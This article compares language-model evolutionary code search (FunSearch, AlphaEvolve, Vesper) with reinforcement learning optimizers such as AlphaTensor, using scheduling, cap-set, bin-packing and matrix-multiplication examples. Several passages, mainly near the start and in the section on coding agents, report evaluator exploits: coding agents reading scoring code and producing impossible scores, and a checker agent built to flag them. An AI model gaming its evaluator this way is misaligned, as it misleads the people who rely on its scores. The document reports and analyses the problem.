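# Language-model evolutionary search as a replacement for purpose-built reinforcement learning optimizers

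## Learned policies and searched programs: the two methods

Some problems are hard to solve, but their proposed solutions are easy to score. Nobody can tell from a list of a thousand computing jobs how best to share them among machines, but a simulator can measure how long a proposed schedule takes. The same is true of finding a way to multiply matrices in fewer steps, or deciding which data a computer should keep in its fast memory. These are optimization problems, in which the goal is to find a candidate solution that scores well on an automatic measure.

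Around 2020, a popular way to attack the harder problems of this kind was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a neural network improves by trial and error. Engineers built a separate agent, called a purpose-built RL optimizer, for each problem, with its own inputs, permitted moves and reward. Since 2023, researchers have applied another method to many of the same problems. A general language model, of the sort behind chatbots, writes candidate programs. A fixed program, the evaluator, runs and scores them, and an evolutionary loop keeps the good ones as material for the next round. The best-known systems are FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind. Here, "program search" means this method, and "proposer" means the language model inside it.

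Both methods need a space of candidates and a way to score them. Reinforcement learning searches over the numbers inside a network, using the network being trained to propose candidates, and produces a learned policy. Language-model evolutionary search works on source code, using a model already trained on other data to propose candidates, and produces a program. A problem small enough to work by hand illustrates these similarities and differences.

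### Three jobs, two machines

Three jobs are waiting for two identical machines. Two take one hour each and the third takes two hours. Whenever a machine is free, a rule determines which job starts on it next, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. If both short jobs start first, the long one waits an hour and the work takes three hours in total. Any other order takes two hours. A heuristic is a fast rule for such choices that usually does well but is not guaranteed to.

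*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) gives the standard vocabulary for treating this as reinforcement learning. The *state* is the information available at each decision, which here is the jobs still waiting and how many more hours each machine will be busy. An *action* is a permitted choice, such as starting a particular job. The *reward* is a number received after an action. In this problem it can be zero until the last job ends and then minus the total hours, so −2 or −3. A *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. A discount factor between 0 and 1 usually shrinks later rewards, but it isn't needed for three jobs.

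A very small policy will do. Give every waiting job a priority,

priority = w₁ × length + w₂ × place in the queue,

and start each job with a probability proportional to *e* raised to its priority. Both weights begin at zero, so all waiting jobs are equally likely. The policy then hits the bad order in one run out of three, and the average finishing time is 2⅓ hours.

A *policy gradient* method shifts the weights in the direction that makes well-rewarded choices more probable. Its simplest version, REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992, plays out a run and then changes each weight by

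learning rate × (reward − average reward) × (sum, over the choices made, of the slope of the log-probability of that choice).

For this policy, each choice contributes to the slope for w₁ the length of the chosen job minus the average length the policy would have chosen. Suppose the jobs arrived in the order 1, 1, 2 and the policy started them in that order. The first choice contributes 1 − 4/3 = −1/3. The second, with a one-hour and a two-hour job left, contributes 1 − 3/2 = −1/2. The last contributes nothing because only one job is left. The sum is −5/6. The reward of −3 is 2/3 below the average, so multiplying −5/6 by −2/3 gives +5/9, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight on length rises by 0.056. The policy is now correctly a little more likely to choose long jobs.

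The same run also raises w₂ by 0.1, because the long job happened to be last in the queue and the update therefore favors late arrivals as well. Queues in which the long job comes first push w₂ back down by the same amount on average. If training mixes the orders evenly, w₂ stays near zero while w₁ climbs, and at w₁ = 3 the policy chooses the bad order about once in 230 runs. A real optimizer uses a neural network with thousands or millions of weights instead of these two, and usually a less noisy update, but it works on the same principle and also depends on what the training examples happen to contain.

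### The same jobs by program search

Program search starts from code, in this example the rule "first come, first served". The evaluator runs this program on three queues, with the long job first in one, in the middle of another and last in the third. It checks that every job ran exactly once and adds up the finishing times. The program scores 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 hours.

The proposer receives this program, its score, and a request for a better version. Suppose it returns two candidates. "Shortest job first" takes three hours on every queue, nine in all, and the loop drops it. "Longest job first" takes six hours in all, and the loop keeps it. No rule can beat that total, because two machines need at least two hours to finish each queue's four hours of work.

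The evaluator needs to check that every job ran. Without this check, a program that never starts the long job would finish each queue in one hour and rank above every rule that runs all the jobs. Such a candidate, which scores well through a flaw in the scoring without doing the task, is an evaluator exploit. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness when its reward is poorly designed.

Here is what each method delivers. From reinforcement learning, a learned policy:

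```
w_length = 3.0
w_place  = 0.0
```

From program search, an evolved program:

```
def next_job(queue, busy_hours):
    longest = max(queue, key=lambda job: job.length)
    return longest
```

On these three queues the learned policy and the searched program behave almost identically, but they can differ on larger problems. With five jobs of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours, longest-first puts the two three-hour jobs on different machines and finishes after seven hours, while putting them on the same machine allows a finish after six. No setting of the policy's two weights reaches six hours for every order of arrival. A larger network with more inputs might, but an engineer has to decide to build it. Program search can change the form of the program itself, so a later proposal can replace priorities with a check of all 32 ways to divide five jobs between two machines. Whether that is an improvement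 depends on the evaluator's time limit, since thirty jobs can be divided in more than a billion ways.

Reinforcement learning also uses more detailed feedback than plain program search. The policy update above used the record of each separate choice. More elaborate versions train a second network to estimate how promising each intermediate state is, which helps when a decision's benefit appears only much later. In plain program search, a candidate gets one score for everything it did, unless the engineer has the evaluator add more information to the next prompt. However, the language model can draw on knowledge from outside the problem. Ronald Graham analyzed longest-first scheduling in the 1960s, and it appears many times in the training data of any model trained on textbooks and public code. The policy started without this knowledge and had to learn to prefer long jobs from its own runs.

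Reinforcement learning updates the network that makes the choices after every run or batch of runs, whereas program search usually leaves the model that proposes programs unchanged and improves the stock of programs it works from.

The policy or program is sometimes a method's output and sometimes only its means of search, because both methods can produce a single answer instead of a rule. For example, a policy might be used to find the best schedule for next Tuesday and then discarded. AlphaTensor, DeepMind's reinforcement learning agent for matrix multiplication, worked this way. According to Chen and Jiang, AlphaTensor searched directly for the pieces of a multiplication algorithm, while AlphaEvolve, on the same problem, searched for programs that would find those pieces.

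### Evolving code before language models

Evolutionary algorithms are much older than the use of language models to propose candidates. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a *population* of candidates, scores them all, and gives the better ones a higher chance of becoming parents (*selection*). It makes new candidates by changing a parent at random (*mutation*) or mixing two parents (*crossover*), then repeats the process. Most designs also protect *diversity*. If the loop in the scheduling problem kept only its single best program, every later proposal would be a variation on longest-first, which is a dead end for the five-job queue. MAP-Elites, a common remedy, sorts candidates into cells by some feature other than the score and keeps the best in each cell, so an unusual candidate competes only with others in its cell.

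Genetic programming applies evolutionary search to programs. Alan Turing suggested something like it in 1950, and John Koza's books made it a field from 1992 onwards. By 2010 Koza had listed 77 results he considered competitive with human work. Classic genetic programming stores a program as a tree, with operations at the branch points and inputs or constants at the tips (the "terminals"). Mutation replaces a random branch with a new random one, and crossover swaps branches between two trees.

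This would work well for the three-job queue. With "length" among the terminals, random mutation would find longest-first almost at once. It would never find "try all 32 divisions" unless someone had included loops and lists in the set of permitted parts. Researchers have used genetic programming for years to evolve dispatching rules for factory scheduling. *EvoDR* (Qiu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes it there because the designer must choose the terminals or the mutation moves in advance, and so fixes much of the answer. Mutating ordinary source code letter by letter would remove this restriction, but the number of possible changes becomes enormous, as *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) notes, and nearly all of them break the program.

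Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, measured how much a trained model helps with this step. They planted up to five bugs in a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. The bugs were four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor. They then counted how often a single mutation repaired every bug. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with each added bug, and with all five it never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. A language model with 300 million parameters, trained on edits that programmers save to GitHub, could repair all five in one step. Its success rate dropped noticeably only at the fifth bug, which differed in type from the others.

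The test somewhat favors the model, because programmers fix misnamed variables every day and the function is a textbook one. Genetic programming is also meant to work over many generations, not in a single step. Still, the experiment isolates what is new. A model that has learned from human edits routinely makes several changes that make sense only together, which random mutation would almost never produce.

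The same team then put the model inside MAP-Elites and gave it one mediocre hand-written program that described a two-dimensional walking robot. Instead of using a mutation rule, they prompted the model with one of three commit messages, chosen at random, such as "Small change to make_walker function". The loop produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs for walking robots, a domain absent from the model's training data. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that the model alone is of little use when the target programs are very far from anything in its training data, whereas genetic programming can in principle evolve programs in any space.

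*Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024) argues that the operators of genetic programming remain, but their implementation is radically different because each becomes a prompt. The factory scheduler of Qiu and colleagues has four such prompts. The first is for a rule that combines the advantages of two parents, the second for a rule completely different in form from the ones shown, the third for an improvement along lines suggested by a second language-model role, and the fourth for a change to the numerical settings only. All four are recognizable as forms of crossover or mutation.

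### Three senses of "displacing"

The claim that program search is displacing reinforcement learning can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

They may mean **a better score on the same problem**. Testing that claim requires the same test cases and scoring, and ideally a comparable amount of computing. On the three-job queues, both methods reach the best possible time, except in rare cases where the learned policy misses it. On the five-job queue, program search could score better, but partly because the policy in that comparison had only two inputs. In real comparisons, too, an old learned policy may score worse than a new program simply because nobody has retrained or enlarged it.

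"Replacement" may mean **replacement in production**, where a company has switched off the learned policy and runs the evolved program on its real machines. A better benchmark score doesn't guarantee this, because the benchmark may leave out something that the operators care about. They may well prefer a three-line function with a slightly worse score, because it takes little compute and is easy to fix at night.

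Calling program search a replacement for reinforcement learning may also mean that it takes **less engineering work for each new problem**. Suppose one of the two machines is replaced by a faster one. The reinforcement learning engineer adds machine speed to the inputs, perhaps changes the actions, and trains again. The user of program search changes the simulator inside the evaluator and restarts the loop. Chen and Jiang give this as a main contrast between AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve. They say that AlphaTensor needs new game rules, a new state description and a new reward for every problem, and that its network is closely tied to the task, while AlphaEvolve carries over with almost no change to its core. They add that AlphaEvolve depends heavily on a good automatic evaluator. Reinforcement learning also needs a simulator or some other source of reward, so program search saves work on everything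 around the evaluator but hardly any on the evaluator itself.

The amount of engineering work saved varies more in practice than this contrast suggests. Qiu and colleagues used a language model to write rules for a factory where parts must be ready together for assembly and all products of an order must ship together. The evolved rules gave less lateness than rules from other automatic design methods, and they beat expert-written rules across 480 test cases in 24 scenarios. But the researchers still did a good deal of engineering for this one problem. They first described the factory as states and actions, much as a reinforcement learning engineer would, with nine groups of features for orders, machines and the links between them. They also designed four prompts, a second language-model role to criticize each rule, and a procedure for feeding expert knowledge into the first generation.

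## FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and how the search loop works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, tackled open problems in mathematics with the loop that Lehman and colleagues had used for walking robots. They called their system FunSearch and tested it mainly on the cap set problem.

A list of *n* numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, can be treated as a point in *n* dimensions. For *n* = 2 there are nine points, which form a three-by-three grid. Three different points lie on a line if their sum in every position is a multiple of 3. So (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) form a line, as do (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0), which wraps around the edge of the grid. A cap set is a set of points containing no line. The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) make a cap set of four, the largest possible in two dimensions. Mathematicians know the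 largest possible size only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, with far too many subsets to check.

### A fixed skeleton and one evolved function

The researchers did not ask the language model for a cap set, or even for a whole program. They wrote most of the program themselves and kept it fixed. In outline, this skeleton does the following:

```
score every point with priority(point, n)
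while some point is still allowed:
    add the allowed point with the highest score
    rule out every point that would complete a line
```

Only the function `priority` evolves. Like the two-weight formula for the waiting jobs, it ranks the options for a procedure that somebody else wrote. The first version returns zero for every point, so the skeleton breaks the ties by taking points in counting order. This keeps exactly the points that have no coordinate equal to 2, so the search in eight dimensions starts from a cap set of 2⁸ = 256 points.

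Because the skeleton never adds a point that completes a line, even a nonsensical priority function yields a valid cap set, though perhaps a small one. In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) describe an open version of FunSearch that they built for working mathematicians. They think the method is most useful in such "hard-soft" settings, where a rigorous check surrounds an imprecise program. However, the search can only find what this greedy procedure can build. How good a priority function is also depends on the skeleton, so an engineer who changes the skeleton has to start the search again.

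### Prompts, filters and islands

The proposer was Codey, a Google model for writing code, and its weights stayed fixed. Each prompt contained two priority functions from earlier in the search, the lower-scoring one named `priority_v0` and the better one `priority_v1`. The prompt ended with the header of a third function, `priority_v2`, and the model wrote its body. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this best-shot prompting. The version numbers alone suggest that the next function should be better than the last.

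Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model made little use of the problem's context and served mainly as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with an occasional interesting idea. Still, the model seems to do better on familiar problems. When Ellenberg and colleagues asked their version of FunSearch for a program that recognizes prime numbers, it often produced a correct one in the first generation. It had much more trouble with numbers that are five less than a prime, although the two problems are formally equally complex.

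The evaluator ran each new function inside the skeleton. For cap sets, it allowed 30 seconds and two gigabytes of memory. It discarded any program that exceeded the limits, crashed or produced invalid output, and stored the rest in a database with their scores.

*Mutation Without Variation* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly observed language models pushing programs towards particular structures when they mutate them. FunSearch's database counters this by dividing programs into *islands*, populations that evolve independently. It had ten islands, each starting from the same initial program, and both functions in a prompt always came from the same island. Every four hours, the system emptied the five islands whose best programs scored lowest and restarted each with the top program from a randomly chosen surviving island. These resets let good ideas spread, while the four hours between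 them give each island time to develop different ones.

Within an island, programs with identical scores on every test input share a cluster, so a hundred rewordings of the same idea don't crowd out everything else. The chance of picking cluster *i*, with score *sᵢ*, is

*Pᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*/*T*),

and inside the chosen cluster shorter programs are more likely. The "temperature" *T* starts at 0.1, sinks towards zero as the island fills with programs, and jumps back to 0.1 after every 30,000. These are very low values. If the score is simply the size of the cap set, a single extra point makes a cluster e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. Selection inside an island is then close to always taking the best, which leaves most of the work of preserving variety to the islands.

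### What FunSearch found

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. The earlier record relied on an elaborate combination of cap sets from lower dimensions, and FunSearch was given no information about such combinations. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran the search 140 times, and only four runs reached 512.

A single run typically used about a million samples from the model. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* gives the cost of a related search that used two million samples from an open model. That search took two days on 15 graphics processors and five ordinary servers, which would cost roughly $800 to $1,400 on Google's cloud. If each of the 140 cap set runs had cost as much, the total would have been between $112,000 and $196,000.

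Runs on small budgets found smaller sets. Ellenberg and colleagues tried seven language models on the eight-dimensional problem, with eight runs each at $0.50 to $20 a run. The best set had 448 points, the same number you get by combining the best sets in six and two dimensions (112 × 4). No model reproduced the published 512-point program, though they might have seen it in training. Spending more on a single run didn't help either. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of eight short runs costing $4 altogether had 379 points, and the better of two long runs at $25 each had 370. This is weak evidence, from one model and very few long runs, but it fits the reasoning behind the islands, that starting afresh can work better than continuing.

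Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap set grows as dimensions are added than about its size in dimension eight. They measure this growth by the *capacity*, the highest value that (size)^(1/*n*) reaches or approaches in any dimension *n*. The 512-point set implies a capacity of at least 512^(1/8), about 2.18, which is below the previously known lower bound of 2.2180. So the team also searched for "admissible sets", which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. This first raised the lower bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it handled the twelve coordinates in four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within any group left the admissible set unchanged. They limited the search to sets with this symmetry, a far smaller space, and reached 2.2202. This was the largest improvement to the lower bound in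 20 years, although the best upper bound is still 2.756.

The other main test was *online bin packing*. Items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin immediately. The goal is to use as few bins as possible. "First fit" uses the first bin with enough room, and "best fit" uses the bin where the item leaves the least space. The FunSearch skeleton put each item in the bin with the highest score, and only the scoring function evolved, starting from best fit.

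The table shows how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum. OR1 to OR4 are standard test sets with increasing numbers of items. In the Weibull columns, item sizes follow a distribution similar to those in many real scheduling problems.

| Rule | OR1 | OR2 | OR3 | OR4 | Weibull, 5,000 items | Weibull, 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 6.42% | 6.45% | 5.74% | 5.23% | 4.23% | 4.00% |
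| Best fit | 5.81% | 6.06% | 5.37% | 4.94% | 3.98% | 3.79% |
| FunSearch | 5.30% | 4.19% | 3.11% | 2.47% | 0.68% | 0.03% |

For the OR sets, the search trained only on instances as small as those in OR1, so the evolved rule's growing lead from OR2 to OR4 shows that it generalizes to larger problems. The rule either fills a bin almost completely or leaves a useful amount of room, which avoids small gaps that no later item will fit. Suppose an item would leave 8 units of space in one bin and 30 in another. Best fit chooses the first bin. The evolved rule scores the bins 0.9 and 0.99, so it chooses the second. If a third bin would have only 1 unit left, it would score 4 and both rules would choose it.

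All ten runs on the Weibull data beat both older rules, so this success was repeatable, unlike the 512-point cap set. But those were simple rules written by people, and the comparison included no learned policy, so it is not evidence that program search does better than reinforcement learning. The later tests of these heuristics, in the section on routing and packing, matter more for that question.

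### From one function to whole files

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues presented AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It keeps FunSearch's loop and enlarges almost every part of it. Their white paper compares the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one Python function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Evaluating one candidate | at most 20 minutes on one CPU | hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
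| Samples from the model | millions | thousands |
| Language models | small, with no benefit from larger ones | the strongest available, with a clear benefit |
| Prompt | earlier programs only | also instructions, results and background material |
| Scores | one | several |

AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, but its searches don't necessarily use less compute. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours on evaluating one candidate. A thousand such evaluations would take 100,000 compute-hours, whereas the priced FunSearch run used under 8,000, with 160 evaluators running for two days. Needing fewer samples lets AlphaEvolve work on problems where a fair test takes hours, such as training a neural network. *X-evolve* (2025) cuts the number of model calls to around 10,000 on problems like FunSearch's without AlphaEvolve's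 larger models, by having each call define a whole space of programs to search instead of a single one.

### One round of AlphaEvolve

The white paper illustrates a round with a program that trains an image classifier. The user puts comments around the parts that may change, here the network's architecture and the training settings. Everything outside these marked blocks stays fixed, like the FunSearch skeleton. The code inside can be crude, but it must already run. The user also writes a function called `evaluate`, which returns one or more numbers, where higher is better.

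Each round, the system first draws a parent program and some *inspirations*, which are other programs that did well. In the example, the parent classifies 86.2% of images correctly and an inspiration 79.6%. The prompt contains both programs and their scores, followed by a request for a new idea. Users can add equations, instructions or whole research papers to the prompt. They can also randomize its wording or let the language model write additional instructions, which evolve in a separate database.

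Two models share the work. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and supplies most of the candidates, while the slower and stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro contributes an occasional better one. In the example the model explains that the network is too small and that its training needs more regularization. It then returns its changes as search-and-replace blocks, of which this is one:

```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    return optax.adam(learning_rate)
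=======
    return optax.adamw(learning_rate, weight_decay=1e-4)
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

The system finds the upper text in the parent program and replaces it with the lower text. A second edit in the same reply increases the number of residual blocks in the network from three to six. If a program is very short or needs rebuilding, the user can have the model rewrite the whole code block.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) sorts such edits into categories that range from changing a single number to restructuring the solution, for example by replacing a 14-sided polygon with two concentric heptagons.

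The new program then goes through an *evaluation cascade*, a series of tests that get harder and take longer. If the full test takes 100 hours per program, testing 1,000 candidates takes 100,000 hours. Running a one-minute test first that removes nine in ten cuts the total to about 10,000 hours. However, the short test can remove a program that would have done well in the full one.

Novikov and colleagues found that optimizing additional scores often improved the one the user cared about. They suggest this may be because programs that excel on different scores are built differently, so the prompts contain more varied examples. A language model can also supply a score, for instance for how simple the code is, but unlike a score computed by fixed code, it inherits the model's errors of judgment.

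The user also chooses what the evolved program does. In FunSearch, the evolved function helped to construct the answer from scratch. For many of its mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved search programs, each of which received the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. The final answer often came from several different programs used in sequence, with early ones making large gains from a crude start and later ones making fine adjustments. Across more than 50 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. The next section compares its matrix multiplication results with those of a reinforcement learning agent.

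### A small MAP-Elites grid

At the end of the round, the program enters the database. Novikov and colleagues describe the database's design as inspired by a combination of islands and MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate in each cell of a grid. In the scheduling example with five jobs (3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours), the grid's two features could be the length of the program and whether it plans ahead.

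| | Under 10 lines | 10 lines or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooses one job at a time** | longest job first: 7 hours | empty |
| **Plans the whole queue** | first three jobs on one machine, the rest on the other: 8 hours | empty |

A new program that puts every job on the same machine needs twelve hours. It is short and chooses one job at a time, so it belongs in the same cell as longest-first, which is faster, and the grid discards it. The crude planner at the bottom left is also slower than longest-first, and a database that kept only the best program would have deleted it. The grid keeps it because it is the best short planner, so it can become a parent. A proposer that sees a program which already divides up the whole queue could get to one that tries all 32 divisions with a small change. That version takes six hours and fills the empty cell at the bottom right.

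Which programs are protected this way depends on the choice of features. If the grid had sorted programs only by length, the crude planner would have shared a cell with longest-first and been discarded.

### Open versions, and agents in place of single calls

Google did not release AlphaEvolve's code, and other groups wrote their own versions. Of these, OpenEvolve follows the original workflow most closely. By default, it uses five islands and copies the top 10% of each island's programs to a neighboring island after every 50 programs, instead of emptying the weak islands. It chooses the parent from the top fifth of programs by score 70% of the time, and from the rest otherwise.

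ShinkaEvolve, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is designed to waste fewer evaluations. It rejects new programs before running them if they are too similar to ones already in the database, and it sends more calls to whichever of its language models has recently produced improvements. CodeEvolve relies more on crossover and also evolves its prompts.

All three usually treat a mutation as one call to a model, which returns code without having run it, so even a trivial error ruins the attempt. A *coding agent* is a language model that can open files, run commands and react to the output over many steps. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that uses one coding agent for each mutation. The agent gets its own working copy of the parent program and up to an hour. Before it submits anything, it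 can run the evaluation, find out why a score is low, fix its own mistakes and look up earlier attempts in the database. Selection and islands work much as before.

To test whether this is worth the computation it takes, Ishibashi and colleagues gave Vesper and OpenEvolve the same model, GPT-5.2-codex, and the same budget of 40 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Each had to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. OpenEvolve produced about 1,500 programs and reached 2.541. Vesper produced about 450, using more than three times as many tokens on each, and reached 2.636. AlphaEvolve's published result also rounds to 2.636, and the best result found by people is 2.634.

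The same number of tokens cost $391 in Vesper and $245 in OpenEvolve. With a budget equal to Vesper's, OpenEvolve stalled at 2.502, but that run used the plain GPT-5.2 model, so it doesn't show how the systems compare at equal spending with the same model. The experiment also covers only one task, with two runs per setting, and Vesper differs from OpenEvolve in several other ways. Still, the gap between the two systems is large compared with the differences among the leading results, and even a small model in Vesper, at $42 a run, did better than OpenEvolve with any model.

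Agents also made evaluator exploits a bigger problem, because they can read the scoring code and test ideas against it. Attempts to hack the objective had already occurred in FunSearch, as Alexander Novikov, who worked on both FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). With GPT-5.2-codex and no countermeasure, Vesper recorded scores above ten billion for circles that have to fit into a square of area 1. OpenEvolve, which limited the same model to single calls, never ranked an impossible score first.

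Ishibashi and colleagues therefore added a second agent that inspects each program and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. It flagged between 8% and 17% of the programs from GPT-5.2-codex, depending on the setting, and none from the smaller model. They conclude that the check improves the search when the model is strong. Their results give little support for that, since the best valid score was 2.63599 with or without the check. On this task it was enough to reject any sum of radii above 3, which had to be false, though that simpler filter would have missed an exploit that inflated the score by only 1%.

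## Matrix multiplication and sorting: AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the computation in a neural network. In 2022, Google DeepMind used AlphaTensor, a purpose-built RL optimizer, to search for ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications of individual numbers. It used AlphaEvolve for the same problem in 2025.

### Strassen's seven multiplications

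The textbook method for two 2×2 matrices needs eight multiplications, because each of the four entries in the result is a sum of two products, such as c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven:

```
m1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)      c11 = m1 + m2 - m4 + m6
m2 = (a12 - a22)(b21 + b22)      c12 = m4 + m5
m3 = (a21 - a11)(b11 + b12)      c21 = m6 + m7
m4 = (a11 + a12) b22             c22 = m1 + m3 + m5 - m7
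m5 = a11 (b12 - b22)
m6 = a22 (b21 - b11)
m7 = (a21 + a22) b11
```

The unwanted products cancel. For example, in c₁₂, m4 contributes a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂ and m5 contributes a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂. Their sum is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the correct entry.

Strassen's method uses 18 additions and subtractions where the textbook method uses four, so it gains little on one pair of 2×2 matrices. It helps more with large matrices because the entries in its formulas can themselves be matrices. To multiply two 4×4 matrices, each is split into four 2×2 blocks. The formulas then require seven block products, each of which takes seven multiplications, for a total of 49 instead of the textbook method's 64. Applying the method recursively to two *n*×*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.807 multiplications instead of *n*³, where 2.807 is log₂7.

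The search for such formulas can be described using a cube of numbers, called a three-dimensional *tensor*. For 2×2 matrices, the cube has 4×4×4 cells, one for each combination of an entry a, an entry b and an entry c. A cell holds 1 if the product of its a and b is a term in the sum that gives its c, and 0 otherwise. Each c is the sum of two such products, so eight cells hold a 1.

Each multiplication adds a simple pattern to the cube. Three lists of weights define it: *u* for the a's, *v* for the b's, and *w* for the results that receive the product. The number in cell (*i*, *j*, *k*) is *uᵢvⱼwₖ*. For m5, *u* picks out a₁₁, *v* is b₁₂ minus b₂₂, and *w* sends the product to c₁₂ and c₂₂. This puts a 1 where a₁₁b₁₂ belongs in c₁₂, but it also fills three cells that should be zero, and other multiplications have to cancel those. An algorithm with *R* multiplications is a set of *R* patterns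 that add up exactly to the cube:

*T* = Σᵣ *u*⁽ʳ⁾ ⊗ *v*⁽ʳ⁾ ⊗ *w*⁽ʳ⁾.

The smallest possible *R* is the *rank* of the tensor. Nobody knows it even for 3×3 matrices, where the best algorithm uses 23 multiplications.

### AlphaTensor's game

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned this decomposition into a single-player game. The state is the cube that remains. On each move, the player chooses *u*, *v* and *w*, with entries from a fixed set such as −2 to 2, and subtracts the resulting pattern from the cube. The aim is to reduce every entry to zero in as few moves as possible. Each move earns a reward of −1, and a player who reaches the move limit with nonzero entries left receives a further penalty equal to an upper bound on the rank of what remains. Reaching all zeros proves that the algorithm is correct,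 so an evaluator exploit is unlikely.

In the game, the textbook method takes eight moves, each clearing one cell. Strassen's method takes seven, but its moves look bad when made. For example, playing m5 first clears one of the eight filled cells but fills three new ones, leaving ten, so a player who always cleared as many cells as possible would never start with m5.

AlphaTensor therefore plans ahead, with a method adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's agent for Go, chess and shogi. A neural network looks at the cube, samples some promising moves, and estimates how many more moves the game will need. It can't rank every move, since most interesting sizes allow more than 10¹² of them, against a few hundred in Go. A tree search then tries out many continuations, at each point following the move with the highest value of

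*Q* + *c* · *π* · √(Σ*N*) / (1 + *N*).

*Q* is the estimated result after that move, *π* is the share of the network's samples that proposed it, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *c* sets how much the search explores. The second term shrinks each time a move is tried, which steers the search toward moves it has tried less often. Training then makes the network more likely to propose the moves that the search tried most. The search also uses optimistic estimates instead of averages, because finding a single excellent game matters more here than playing well on average.

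Much of AlphaTensor was built specifically for tensors. Fawzi and colleagues designed a network whose attention layers work on three two-dimensional views of the cube. Building a cube from patterns is much easier than splitting one into them, so they generated five million random examples with known solutions for the network to imitate. They also rewrote each target in about 100,000 equivalent forms, since a solution to any of them converts into a solution to the original. Training ran for a week on 64 cores of Google's TPU v3 accelerators, while another 1,600 processes played games on the newer TPU v4.

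A single AlphaTensor agent was trained on all matrix sizes up to 5×5, and its designers found that it transferred techniques between sizes. In ordinary arithmetic, it found a way to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix in 76 multiplications, down from the previous record of 80. It also found more than 14,000 essentially different algorithms for multiplying 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic with 49 multiplications, but none with fewer.

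AlphaTensor found an algorithm that multiplies 4×4 matrices using 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. The algorithm relies on two copies of an unwanted product cancelling each other. With ordinary numbers, they add up to twice that product instead, so the algorithm gives wrong answers.

### AlphaEvolve's search program

Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a short program that looks for decompositions by numerical optimization rather than by playing this game. AlphaEvolve improved the program through the usual loop of proposals and scores. The program picks a number of patterns, say 48, fills their lists with random values, and measures the squared difference between their sum and the target cube. Then it repeatedly adjusts all the values to reduce the error.

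This kind of search often stalls, or ends close to a solution with decimal values that don't quite work. Many of the evolved changes address these two problems. One version, reached after 15 mutations, adds random noise to the values to get a stalled search moving again, and a penalty that pulls each value towards a whole number or half-integer. It also limits very large values and sets new ranges for the learning rate and other settings.

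The evaluator ran each program on several matrix sizes from many random starting points. It rounded the results to the nearest integer or half-integer so that only exact algorithms counted. The score combined the fewest multiplications reached with the share of starting points that reached them. This share matters because most improvements to the search program are too small to save a whole multiplication.

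AlphaEvolve's programs beat the best known result for 14 combinations of matrix sizes. AlphaTensor trained only on dimensions up to five, and only three of the 14 are in that range. The first three rows below show those sizes, and the next two show sizes where AlphaEvolve matched the best known result. AlphaTensor's figures are for ordinary arithmetic.

| Matrices | AlphaTensor, 2022 | Best known before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve, 2025 |
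|---|---|---|---|
| 2×4 by 4×5 | 33 | 33 | 32 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 49 | 48, with complex numbers |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | 63 | 62 | 61 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 98 | 93 | 93 |

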